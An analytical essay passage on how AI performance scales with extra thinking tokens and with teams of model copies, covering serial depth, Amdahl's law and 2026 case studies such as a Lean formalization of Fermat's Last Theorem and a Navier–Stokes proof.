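Without feedback, a model often stops producing new answers long before it runs out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is clearly wrong when a model keeps repeating the same answer.

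Extra thinking can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 math contest problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large gain from switching reasoning on. Raising the token limit after that helped very little, because the models used only 7% to 20% of their allowed tokens at the medium setting.

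In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, a higher effort setting changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score by −1.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. This is weak evidence that extra computation doesn't help, because the model used only 12% more tokens at that setting. Even on a curve as steep as FrontierMath's, that increase would add just half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect. In a more informative test, combining three runs by vote or consensus made almost no difference. Using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points, so the model had produced better answers but couldn't identify them.

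### Do better models get more from extra thinking?

The planner with better judgement gained more from every extra unit of compute, and most of AISI's measurements suggest that newer models do too. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, AISI found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8.

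McFadyen and colleagues analysed the sources of such gains on six tests. Newer models solved problems that older ones couldn't on all six, and succeeded more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four. So progress over this period extended what the models could do more than it reduced the thinking they needed.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is less sure that the curves are getting steeper. In this analysis, newer models score higher with the same number of tokens and level off later, but the gain per extra token shows no consistent trend. The difference may come from the tests. The best recent models already score close to full marks on several of those in the analysis, such as the contest mathematics that OpenAI used for o1, while AISI used longer tasks and much larger budgets.

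Difficulty also matters in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two models that OpenAI released on the same day. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more, probably because the larger one had less room to improve. We would expect this from the planner, since good judgement makes little difference to a one-step plan.

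As Hallie reported, a stronger model can cost less on hard work. The difference was large in *OpenRUA* (2026), where language models controlled robots. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time and cost $93.30 per success. Claude Fable 5.1 cost more per token, but it succeeded 75% of the time and cost $11.20 per success.

### What a capped score can't show

Nearly all of these tests have a maximum score, so their curves must level off however useful the extra thinking is. Even before that, the way a test spaces its tasks can make good returns look poor. For example, a test might have ten tasks that take a person 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes. If a model can finish tasks twice as long when it uses twice as many tokens, its returns don't diminish, but its score rises by only one task per doubling, which is a logarithmic curve. Once the model has finished the 512-minute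 task, the curve is flat, and a reader might conclude that more thinking is useless.

A capped score can show that extra compute helps and allow a fair comparison of two models with the same budget, but it can't show how much the extra compute helps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes fixing a target score instead and reporting the budget each model needs to reach it. This avoids the ceiling but gives no figure for a model that can't reach the target on any budget.

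Measuring the length of the tasks removes most of the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks about seven times as long, from about 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. In a separate study reported by The Decoder, five times as many tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

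Those returns diminish, but much more slowly than logarithmic returns would. Over these ranges the horizon grew roughly as the 0.65 and 0.76 powers of the number of tokens, which is faster than a square root. If the value of a task is proportional to the time a person would need for it, then by the earlier formula for an agent's demand, an agent on one of these curves that became twice as efficient would buy between about 3.6 and 9 times as much hardware. Cybersecurity is a favourable case, however, because an agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked.

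The curves eventually flatten. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data on software tasks to show that a model's returns increase at first, so that doubling the spending more than doubles the time horizon. Past a "sweet spot" they diminish, and eventually the horizon stops growing. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work for 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour for two-hour tasks. These figures are probably too high, because they rely on estimated prices and because the budget for a two-hour horizon also covers successes on much longer tasks. But all the models in the data levelled off, while the people they were compared with did not. A software engineer can usually finish an eight-hour task as well as a one-hour task, and charges about eight times as much for it.

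## Which hard problems can be divided among many workers

When one copy of a model stops making progress, as the models in METR's data eventually did, extra copies may help, but only if the task can be divided among them. Four painters can paint four walls in the time one painter needs for one wall, but a hundred painters still have to wait for the first coat to dry before they start the second. Computer scientists describe this limit using a task's total work, which is the number of operations it needs, and its serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

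### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions. If one person keeps a running total, each addition has to wait for the one before it, so the depth is also 999. A team can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and continue until one number is left. This still takes 999 additions, but they fit into 10 rounds, so the depth is 10.

A team of 500 can do each round in one step and finish in 10 steps. A team of 100 needs five steps for the first round, three for the second, two for the third and one for each of the remaining seven, which makes 17. In 1974 the computer scientist Richard Brent proved a general rule. If a task has total work W and depth D, then n workers need at most

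W/n + D

steps. To see why, sort the operations into D layers so that each layer uses only results from earlier ones. With n workers, a layer of w operations takes at most w/n steps plus one for the leftovers, and adding up the layers gives the formula. For the team of 100, the bound is about 20 steps. No team can finish in fewer than W/n steps or in fewer than D, so the bound is at most twice the best possible time.

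W/D is therefore roughly the number of workers a task can keep busy, which is about 100 for the sum. Well below that number, doubling the team nearly halves the time. Well above it, extra workers have almost nothing to do. The rule assumes that workers get each other's results instantly and without effort, which is far from true of people or AI agents.

For language models, we can measure depth in tokens. Suppose a problem needs a chain of reasoning 10 million tokens long, and the fastest available copy generates 200 tokens a second. The problem then takes about 14 hours, whether the agent runs one copy or a million.

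### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Even a short serial part puts a low ceiling on what a large team can achieve, as the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967. If a share s of the task is serial and the rest divides perfectly, the speedup from n workers is

1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

The table shows the speedup when 5% of the task is serial. It also gives the exponent λ that would produce the same speedup under the earlier rule that n agents finish a task n^λ times as fast as one.

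| Workers | Speedup on the same task | Equivalent λ | Speedup if the task grows with the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.84 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.61 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.43 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 0.33 | 9,500 |

No team can do this task more than 20 times as fast as one worker, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. λ therefore falls towards zero as the team grows, even if the workers coordinate perfectly. Naam's pessimistic conclusion depends on λ being this low. Extrapolating from a λ measured on small teams can greatly overestimate what 10,000 copies would achieve on the same task.

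John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on larger problems, and that larger problems often have a smaller serial share. Suppose a task takes one worker 100 hours, of which 5 are serial. A hundred workers could finish it in just under 6 hours. They could instead spend the full 100 hours on a larger version with the same 5 serial hours and 9,500 hours of work that they can share. One worker would need 9,505 hours for that, so the speedup is about 95. The last column of the table follows this rule. Gustafson reported speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors for three engineering problems, including calculating the stresses in a beam.

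Amdahl's law holds the task fixed and Gustafson's holds the time fixed, so the two are consistent. Gustafson's figures apply only if someone wants a larger version of the task and its serial part stays small. Doubling the area of a weather forecast doubles the work without increasing the depth, which is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, but doubling the number of days doubles the depth too. An agent that wants to prove one particular theorem gains nothing from a larger problem. If it wants to prove as many theorems as possible, it can give each copy a different one, and Amdahl's limit will barely constrain it.

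### Problems that may never divide well

Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time limited by some power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. The class NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in a time limited by some power of log n, where the number of processors may grow as some power of n. Matrix multiplication is in NC. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, none of which depends on another, so a trillion processors could do them all in one step and then add up the products for every entry in 14 more.

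Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the whole team's work in turn. Most experts believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody seems to have proved or disproved this by early December 2026. The more famous P versus NP question was also still open on 3 December, when Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He explains that proving that P and NP differ would require showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. Proving that a problem lies outside NC is difficult for a similar reason, because the proof must rule out every efficient parallel method.

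P-complete problems are the most likely to lie outside NC. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate any other problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the final output of a circuit of logic gates for given inputs. Each gate produces a 0 or a 1 from the circuit's inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. The obvious method goes through the gates in order. If the longest chain has a million gates, this takes a million steps, and nobody knows a method that is much faster for every circuit.

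Many workers can still greatly speed up the solution of some P-complete problems. Rule 110 is a simple program that starts from a row of 0s and 1s and computes each cell of the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Predicting what it will produce is P-complete. For a million cells and a million rows, the direct method takes 10^12 updates. The rows must be computed in order, which gives a depth of a million, but all the cells in a row can be updated at once, so a million workers could finish almost a million times as fast as one. If P and NC differ, no team of feasible size could always cut the number of steps from a million to a few hundred. That limit matters a lot to theorists, but a thousand copies could still do the work almost a thousand times as fast as one.

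### What parallel thinking can't replace

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, requires longer chains of steps, not just more parallel computation. They compare a stack of easy sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total computation. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, but not the hard one, where each square depends on others.

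One physical example is predicting where balls end up when they bounce off each other and off walls. The balls can be arranged to act as logic gates, so this is in general as hard as working out a circuit's output.

A team could try to avoid working through a long chain of steps in order by guessing every step at once and checking all the links in parallel. The checking is quick, but if each of 100 steps could go two ways, the team might need about 10^30 guesses to find the right chain.

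The hypothesis also explains why written reasoning helps language models. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass is equally deep for easy and hard questions. Each token it writes can depend on the tokens before it, so a longer answer allows a longer chain of dependent steps.

Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on contest mathematics, where one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter chains that together used as many tokens. Other researchers found the same on graduate-level science questions. In a simulation of humanoid movement, a control network with eight layers did better than one with four layers, each 16 times as wide.

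The voting experiments are good evidence that many short attempts can't replace a long one. They are weaker evidence about teams, because voters never see each other's work. In Park and colleagues' experiments, copies that shared results did much better than copies that worked alone. Liu and colleagues also accept that their theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that most cases people meet in practice may divide well or allow an approximate answer. A school mathematics question with eight steps belongs to a type of problem that is P-complete in general, but eight steps are few enough for any worker to do in sequence.

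A mind that cares mostly about deep problems has more use for a faster chip than for more copies of itself. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors that run a single chain of steps faster, not only in ones that do more things at once.

### What teams gained and lost on six kinds of task

Huxiu's figures for the gains and losses of agent teams come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). They published the study in December 2025 and later extended it to 260 combinations of model, task and team.

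The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent gave work to three others and combined the results. In a decentralised team, three agents debated over three rounds until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had a lead agent but also let the others message each other. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had a smaller budget than the single agent had.

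The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the best and worst reported change when a team did the same tasks. The changes are relative, so a gain of 9.2% on web research means a rise from 31.8% to 34.7%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
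| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis could be divided among several agents. One could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft objects in the right order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the job among three agents, but only the third did anything necessary. The first looked up the recipe, which takes a moment, and the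 second checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

The teams did worse on planning because their members shared a fixed budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so every needless step left fewer tokens for the necessary ones. Serial depth alone doesn't explain the losses, since by Brent's bound extra workers on a serial task should be idle but harmless. A team with extra tokens might have matched the single agent. The study is therefore good evidence on whether a team or a single agent makes better use of a fixed budget, but it doesn't show what a team could do with more compute.

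Kim and colleagues say their most robust finding is that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the two sets they added later. The office tasks don't fit the pattern, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already had a success rate of 62.9%. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how quickly the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves. If all 260 results were independent, chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about once in 250 studies. But the results come from only six sets of tasks, and after allowing for that, the probability is about one in ten. Some decline is likely, but the threshold could easily be somewhere else.

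The researchers tried three newer models on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

GPT-5.2, the model that did best alone, again gained least from a team, and its gain of three points on 100 questions could be luck. However, the two Gemini models gained far more than the 9.2% average for the older models, so newer models don't necessarily have less use for teams. Independent teams, which had done badly with the older models, did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models but worse with GPT-5.2. These models date from late 2025, and the researchers did not use them to repeat the planning tasks, where the losses had been largest.

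### A compiler and the bug that stopped sixteen agents

A project can be easy to divide among workers at one stage and almost impossible to divide at the next. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a chip. Over two weeks, the copies wrote 140 million tokens and produced 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three kinds of chip.

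The team had no leader. Each copy chose a task and claimed it by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the system made the second one choose again. This worked well at first because Carlini had collected many separate tests, so each copy could pick a different failing test and fix the cause. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy worked on getting a different small existing program to compile.

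Then they reached the Linux kernel, which either works as a whole or doesn't. All sixteen copies hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one copy.

Carlini got the team making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, a copy could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. If one of 4,096 files is faulty, halving the suspects each time finds it in 12 tries. This let different copies look for different bugs in different files. After that, they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

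The kernel's bugs were largely independent, but they had to be fixed one at a time because the original test revealed nothing about the second bug until somebody had fixed the first. Carlini's test let workers find the bugs separately, like adding clicks to the combination lock. Large mathematical proofs also divide well when a computer can check each part separately.

The method needed a working compiler to fill in for the missing parts, and somebody building the first machine of its kind has nothing to use in their place. Carlini also found that adding copies didn't solve some problems. The team never wrote a working version of the component that starts Linux on ordinary PC chips. Its attempt produced more than 60 kilobytes of code, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler relies on GCC for that step. By the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini doesn't report how long a single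 copy would take to do the same job, so we can't tell how large the speedup was.

### When a team is faster than one agent

A team that divides a task has to do some work that a single agent avoids. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two such costs. Each worker may have to rediscover facts and decisions that the agent who planned the job already knows, and somebody has to fix the inconsistencies between the finished parts. They turn this into a rule for any group of subtasks that don't depend on each other. Parallel work is faster if

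longest subtask + rediscovery + fixing inconsistencies < sum of all subtasks.

The first term on the left is the group's depth and the right-hand side is its total work, so this is close to Brent's reasoning with coordination overhead added.

Their system, SquidAgent, estimates all these quantities in output tokens before it starts. Models are much better at predicting how much they will write than how long it will take. Across 59 subtasks, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.77, compared with 0.16 for time. To reduce both kinds of coordination overhead, the system starts each worker as a copy of the planning agent, with everything that agent has read and decided, and writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, before the workers begin.

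Suppose four subtasks need 10,000, 8,000, 7,000 and 5,000 tokens. A single agent writes all 30,000 in sequence. A team works on the subtasks in parallel, so its finishing time depends on its longest path. If coordination adds 4,000 tokens, that path is 14,000 tokens and the team finishes in less than half the time. If coordination adds 8,000, the path is 18,000 tokens and the team should still be faster, but SquidAgent would use a single agent. It divides the work only when it predicts a speedup of more than 1.9 times, to allow for errors in its estimates. In both cases, the team writes more tokens in total than the single agent.

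Lin and colleagues tested SquidAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine jobs that involved writing several files, such as a collection of browser games or a set of lecture slides. On average, it finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's standard programming agent, and scored about the same for quality. This gain is modest, given that the jobs averaged six or seven subtasks and were chosen to include many separate parts. Five of the six other systems they tried produced fewer words per second than Claude Code.

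One job was a reference book on discrete mathematics with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. The chapters were worth writing in parallel, but the appendices weren't, because making them agree took more time than the team saved. The system produced 34 to 41 words per second when it wrote the appendices in parallel, and 45 to 51 when one agent wrote them in turn. Lin and colleagues used this job to set their threshold of 1.9, so it isn't an independent test of the threshold. But on four jobs, a version that always divided the work when it could was 32% slower than the system that chose when to divide it.

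### Can a cleverer mind find new ways to divide a problem?

Serial depth depends on the method as well as the problem, and people have often found methods that replace a long sequence of steps with work done in parallel. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes about 1,000 steps, because we work from right to left and each digit may depend on a 1 carried from the digit before. But a worker on the left half can prepare two answers, one in case a 1 is carried from the right half and one in case it isn't, and choose between them when the right half is finished. If workers keep halving the numbers in this way, about 10 rounds of choosing are enough. Computer chips have used similar methods for decades.

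A harder problem is pairing off two groups of people so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to date. With 20 people on each side, there are about 2 × 10^18 possible pairings. The textbook method starts with a few couples and improves the arrangement one change at a time, so it seems hard to divide among workers. If many processors each choose a couple at the same time, they may choose couples from different complete arrangements that don't fit together.

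In the 1980s, Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani got around this by giving each possible couple a random weight, so that one complete arrangement very likely had a lower total weight than all the others. Each processor could then check whether a different couple belonged to that arrangement, without needing the other processors' results. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers posted a proof in June 2026 that processors can do this equally fast without random numbers. That would put the problem in NC and settle a question that had been open since the 1980s.

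So insight can make a task more suitable for a team, and a more intelligent mind would probably find more methods for doing this. If P and NC differ, no such method will work for every case of a P-complete problem, though the mind may still solve an easier problem that serves its purpose. There is less evidence that AI agents already find good ways to divide work on their own. Carlini himself had to find the division that rescued his compiler project, and the lead agents in the Minecraft tasks divided work they should have left whole.

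A better way to divide a problem doesn't necessarily reduce the computation it needs. In the addition example, workers prepare two answers for most parts of the sum and throw one away, so they finish far sooner but do at least twice the work. A mind that is good at dividing problems could therefore want both more copies and more total compute, if it values the time saved.

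## What large teams of AI copies have achieved

In 2026, AI companies assigned teams of 16 to about 10,000 copies to single projects, and some teams finished in days what experts had expected to take years. The contribution of the extra copies is harder to measure, because the companies often gave their largest teams their newest models as well.

| Project | Copies | Time | Output tokens | Tokens per copy |
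| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | 9 million |
| Search for software flaws (Anthropic) | 45 | – | 27 million | 0.6 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August (Anthropic) | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | about 100 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Euler equations (OpenAI) | nearly 100 | 50 hours | – | – |
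| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 13 million |

The figure of 100 million tokens per copy assumes that the August team had about 60 copies.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which is 129 pages long. Mathematicians then wanted to formalize it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This is a huge job because a proof for human readers skips steps that experts find obvious and builds on centuries of published work, only a tiny part of which exists in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize the theorem in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

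Anthropic announced in September that a team of Claude copies had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as the main library of formalized mathematics contains. They did not have to discover a proof, however. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard explains that they followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, not the more modern proof that he is formalizing himself.

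Anthropic's first attempts failed. The copies had some early success, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the copies duplicated each other's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the team to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had designed for dividing up proofs.

Prove2Me keeps a map of mathematical statements, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. When a copy can't prove a statement directly but sees that it would follow from simpler ones, it adds those to the map. Other copies can search the platform for unproved statements that are ready to work on, and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems, averaging about 440 lines each. The team generated roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem, including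 failed attempts.

To use a theorem, a copy needs its exact statement but not its proof. One copy can therefore build on a theorem while another is still proving it, so the team doesn't have to prove a long chain of theorems in order. But if a statement turned out to be false, any work that relied on it would be ruined. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other copies usually checked whether a statement was true before any copy tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

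According to the same account, the team had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, so its pace rose from around 1,000 a day to around 4,000. If it had reached a long stretch of work that had to be done one step at a time, the kind Amdahl's law describes, we would expect its pace to have fallen. This suggests that more copies could have finished sooner, though the evidence is rough because theorems vary in size.

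The team needed many copies to finish in 11 days, because one copy writing 50 tokens a second would take almost four years to write 6 billion tokens. But the failed attempts had also used several copies, and this one succeeded because of a change in how the copies kept track of the work. People did little of the organising during the run. They occasionally suggested what to do next, and the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

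### A thousand copies with a head start

In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had produced a proof of the same theorem in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. Martin and his colleagues call this a toy experiment. They wanted to find out whether a team could do this with general-purpose tools, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work.

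They told the lead copy to split the problem into parts and assign them to the 999 helpers. The helpers were to ask the lead about any unclear task. They gave no other advice on how to organise. Each copy worked on its own version of the files and submitted finished proofs to a shared main version, where a program checked them. The copies tracked the work in their shared database instead of using Prove2Me's map.

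The copies also had a head start. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (small supporting theorems) from the August proof. The milestones probably helped a lot, because a team can divide up a proof only once somebody has worked out which intermediate statements it needs. The August team had to work these out as it went along.

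The team of 1,000 was nine times as fast because it used a third as many output tokens and wrote them about three times as fast. Adding copies can explain the faster writing, though the model may also have contributed, since Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Adding copies probably doesn't explain the lower token count, because larger teams usually need more tokens in total. The likelier causes are the better model, the milestones and the lemmas. So the extra copies probably sped up the work by a factor of three at most.

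That is a small gain for a team at least ten times as large. The 1,000 copies together wrote only as much as 390 copies would write at a steady 50 tokens a second. They may have spent much of their time reading, waiting for Lean to check a proof, or waiting for instructions from the lead.

Larger teams also need more ordinary computing. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 copies. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-copy runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so it gave each of the 1,000 copies its own virtual machine.

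Anthropic charges outside customers $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At those prices, the output would have cost about $300,000 in August, when the team used an internal model comparable to Fable 5.1, and $80,000 in November. These figures leave out the machines that ran Lean and the tokens the copies read, which could add a lot.

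### Ten thousand copies on the Navier–Stokes problem

Both Fermat teams had a known proof to follow, but OpenAI's team had to find a new one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million.

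OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a breakdown is possible. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spiralling inward and stretching out like spaghetti, and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI began on 1 September with a new internal model that was still in training but already much more capable than its GPT-6 Astra. It divided copies of the model into groups and set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and some others. Copies could exchange messages only within their group. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. A large team can pursue both answers at once, while a person working alone would have to guess which was more likely and try that first.

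The first breakthrough came from a much smaller group of nearly 100 copies, working on one of the problems OpenAI considered easier. In about 50 hours, they solved a similar question about the Euler equations for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. OpenAI then moved copies from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It later used its programming agent Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the other groups. It also switched the copies to a further trained version of the model during the run.

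A group of about 10,000 copies found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first copies started. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so at most about 38 hours passed between the two results. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and check it.

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the copies wrote far more on their own than to each other. If the group of 10,000 did all the work, each copy sent about three messages an hour.

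OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million at the same prices.

According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they published it.

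This run doesn't show whether 10,000 copies were necessary, because OpenAI changed the number of copies, the model, the hints and the flow of ideas between groups, all within four days. Ord estimates that a team of 10,000 works 10 to 25 times as fast as a team of 100. At that rate, a team of 100 with the same model and hints would have needed between five weeks and three months. If so, the extra copies mostly saved time, which is close to Naam's view of what copies can do. But Ord's estimate comes from much smaller teams, and it assumes that 100 copies would have found the proof eventually. They might have got stuck on an approach that a larger team would have abandoned for a better one.

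### What small teams achieved

The Euler result was also major, and it took about a hundredth as many copies as the Navier–Stokes proof. In August, OpenAI's Astra had already found new results on ten open problems for about $200 each in tokens. At Astra's prices, the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost more than 30,000 times as much as each of those results.

Formalizing known mathematics doesn't always need a large team either. Vinogradov's theorem, first proved in 1937, is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic's researchers had Claude agents formalize it in three days, using Prove2Me and three of the company's personal subscriptions.

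These cases show that a good model can do important work without thousands of copies. They are weaker evidence that large teams are wasteful, because we hear much more about the problems small teams solved than about those they failed to solve. OpenAI moved thousands of copies to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler solution made that problem look promising. An agent with a limited budget could do the same, starting with small teams on many problems and adding copies where a team makes progress.

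### Forty-five copies looking for software flaws

Finding security flaws is easy to divide, because each copy can search one part of a program without waiting for the others. Anthropic tested whether copies do this better when they cooperate. It gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The copies shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other copies worked independently, each on an assigned section of the projects' core code.

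| | Cooperating copies | Independent copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws found in core code | about 133 | 21 |
| Core-code flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The team seems to have found three times as many flaws per token as the independent copies. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent copies weren't looking. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code alone.

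The team is still somewhat ahead in the last row, but 21 flaws are few enough that luck could explain part of the difference. The comparison also counts all the team's tokens, including those it used outside the core code, which makes the team look worse than it was. But the team could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while each independent copy had to search its own section. Much of the team's advantage may come from that freedom. Anthropic could have given independent copies the same freedom, though several might then have searched the same places.

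Cooperation did change how the copies worked. Team members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such teams will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. The two methods found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. The same calculation gives about 230 flaws in the core code (133 × 21/12). The true number is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to find and miss the same flaws. Having so many left to find would help explain why the team kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate.

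Changing the model mattered more than cooperation did. When Anthropic ran the cooperative search with Claude Opus 4.8, the copies found 41 flaws instead of 266. Unless the Opus team used far fewer tokens, this more than sixfold difference is much larger than the per-token gap between cooperating and independent copies on the same code.

### Better organisation with the same model

Cursor's two attempts at building the database program SQLite show how much organisation can matter. Both teams worked from SQLite's documentation, and *Cursor Agent Swarms* compares their results with the same model:

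| | Old team | New team |
| --- | --- | --- |
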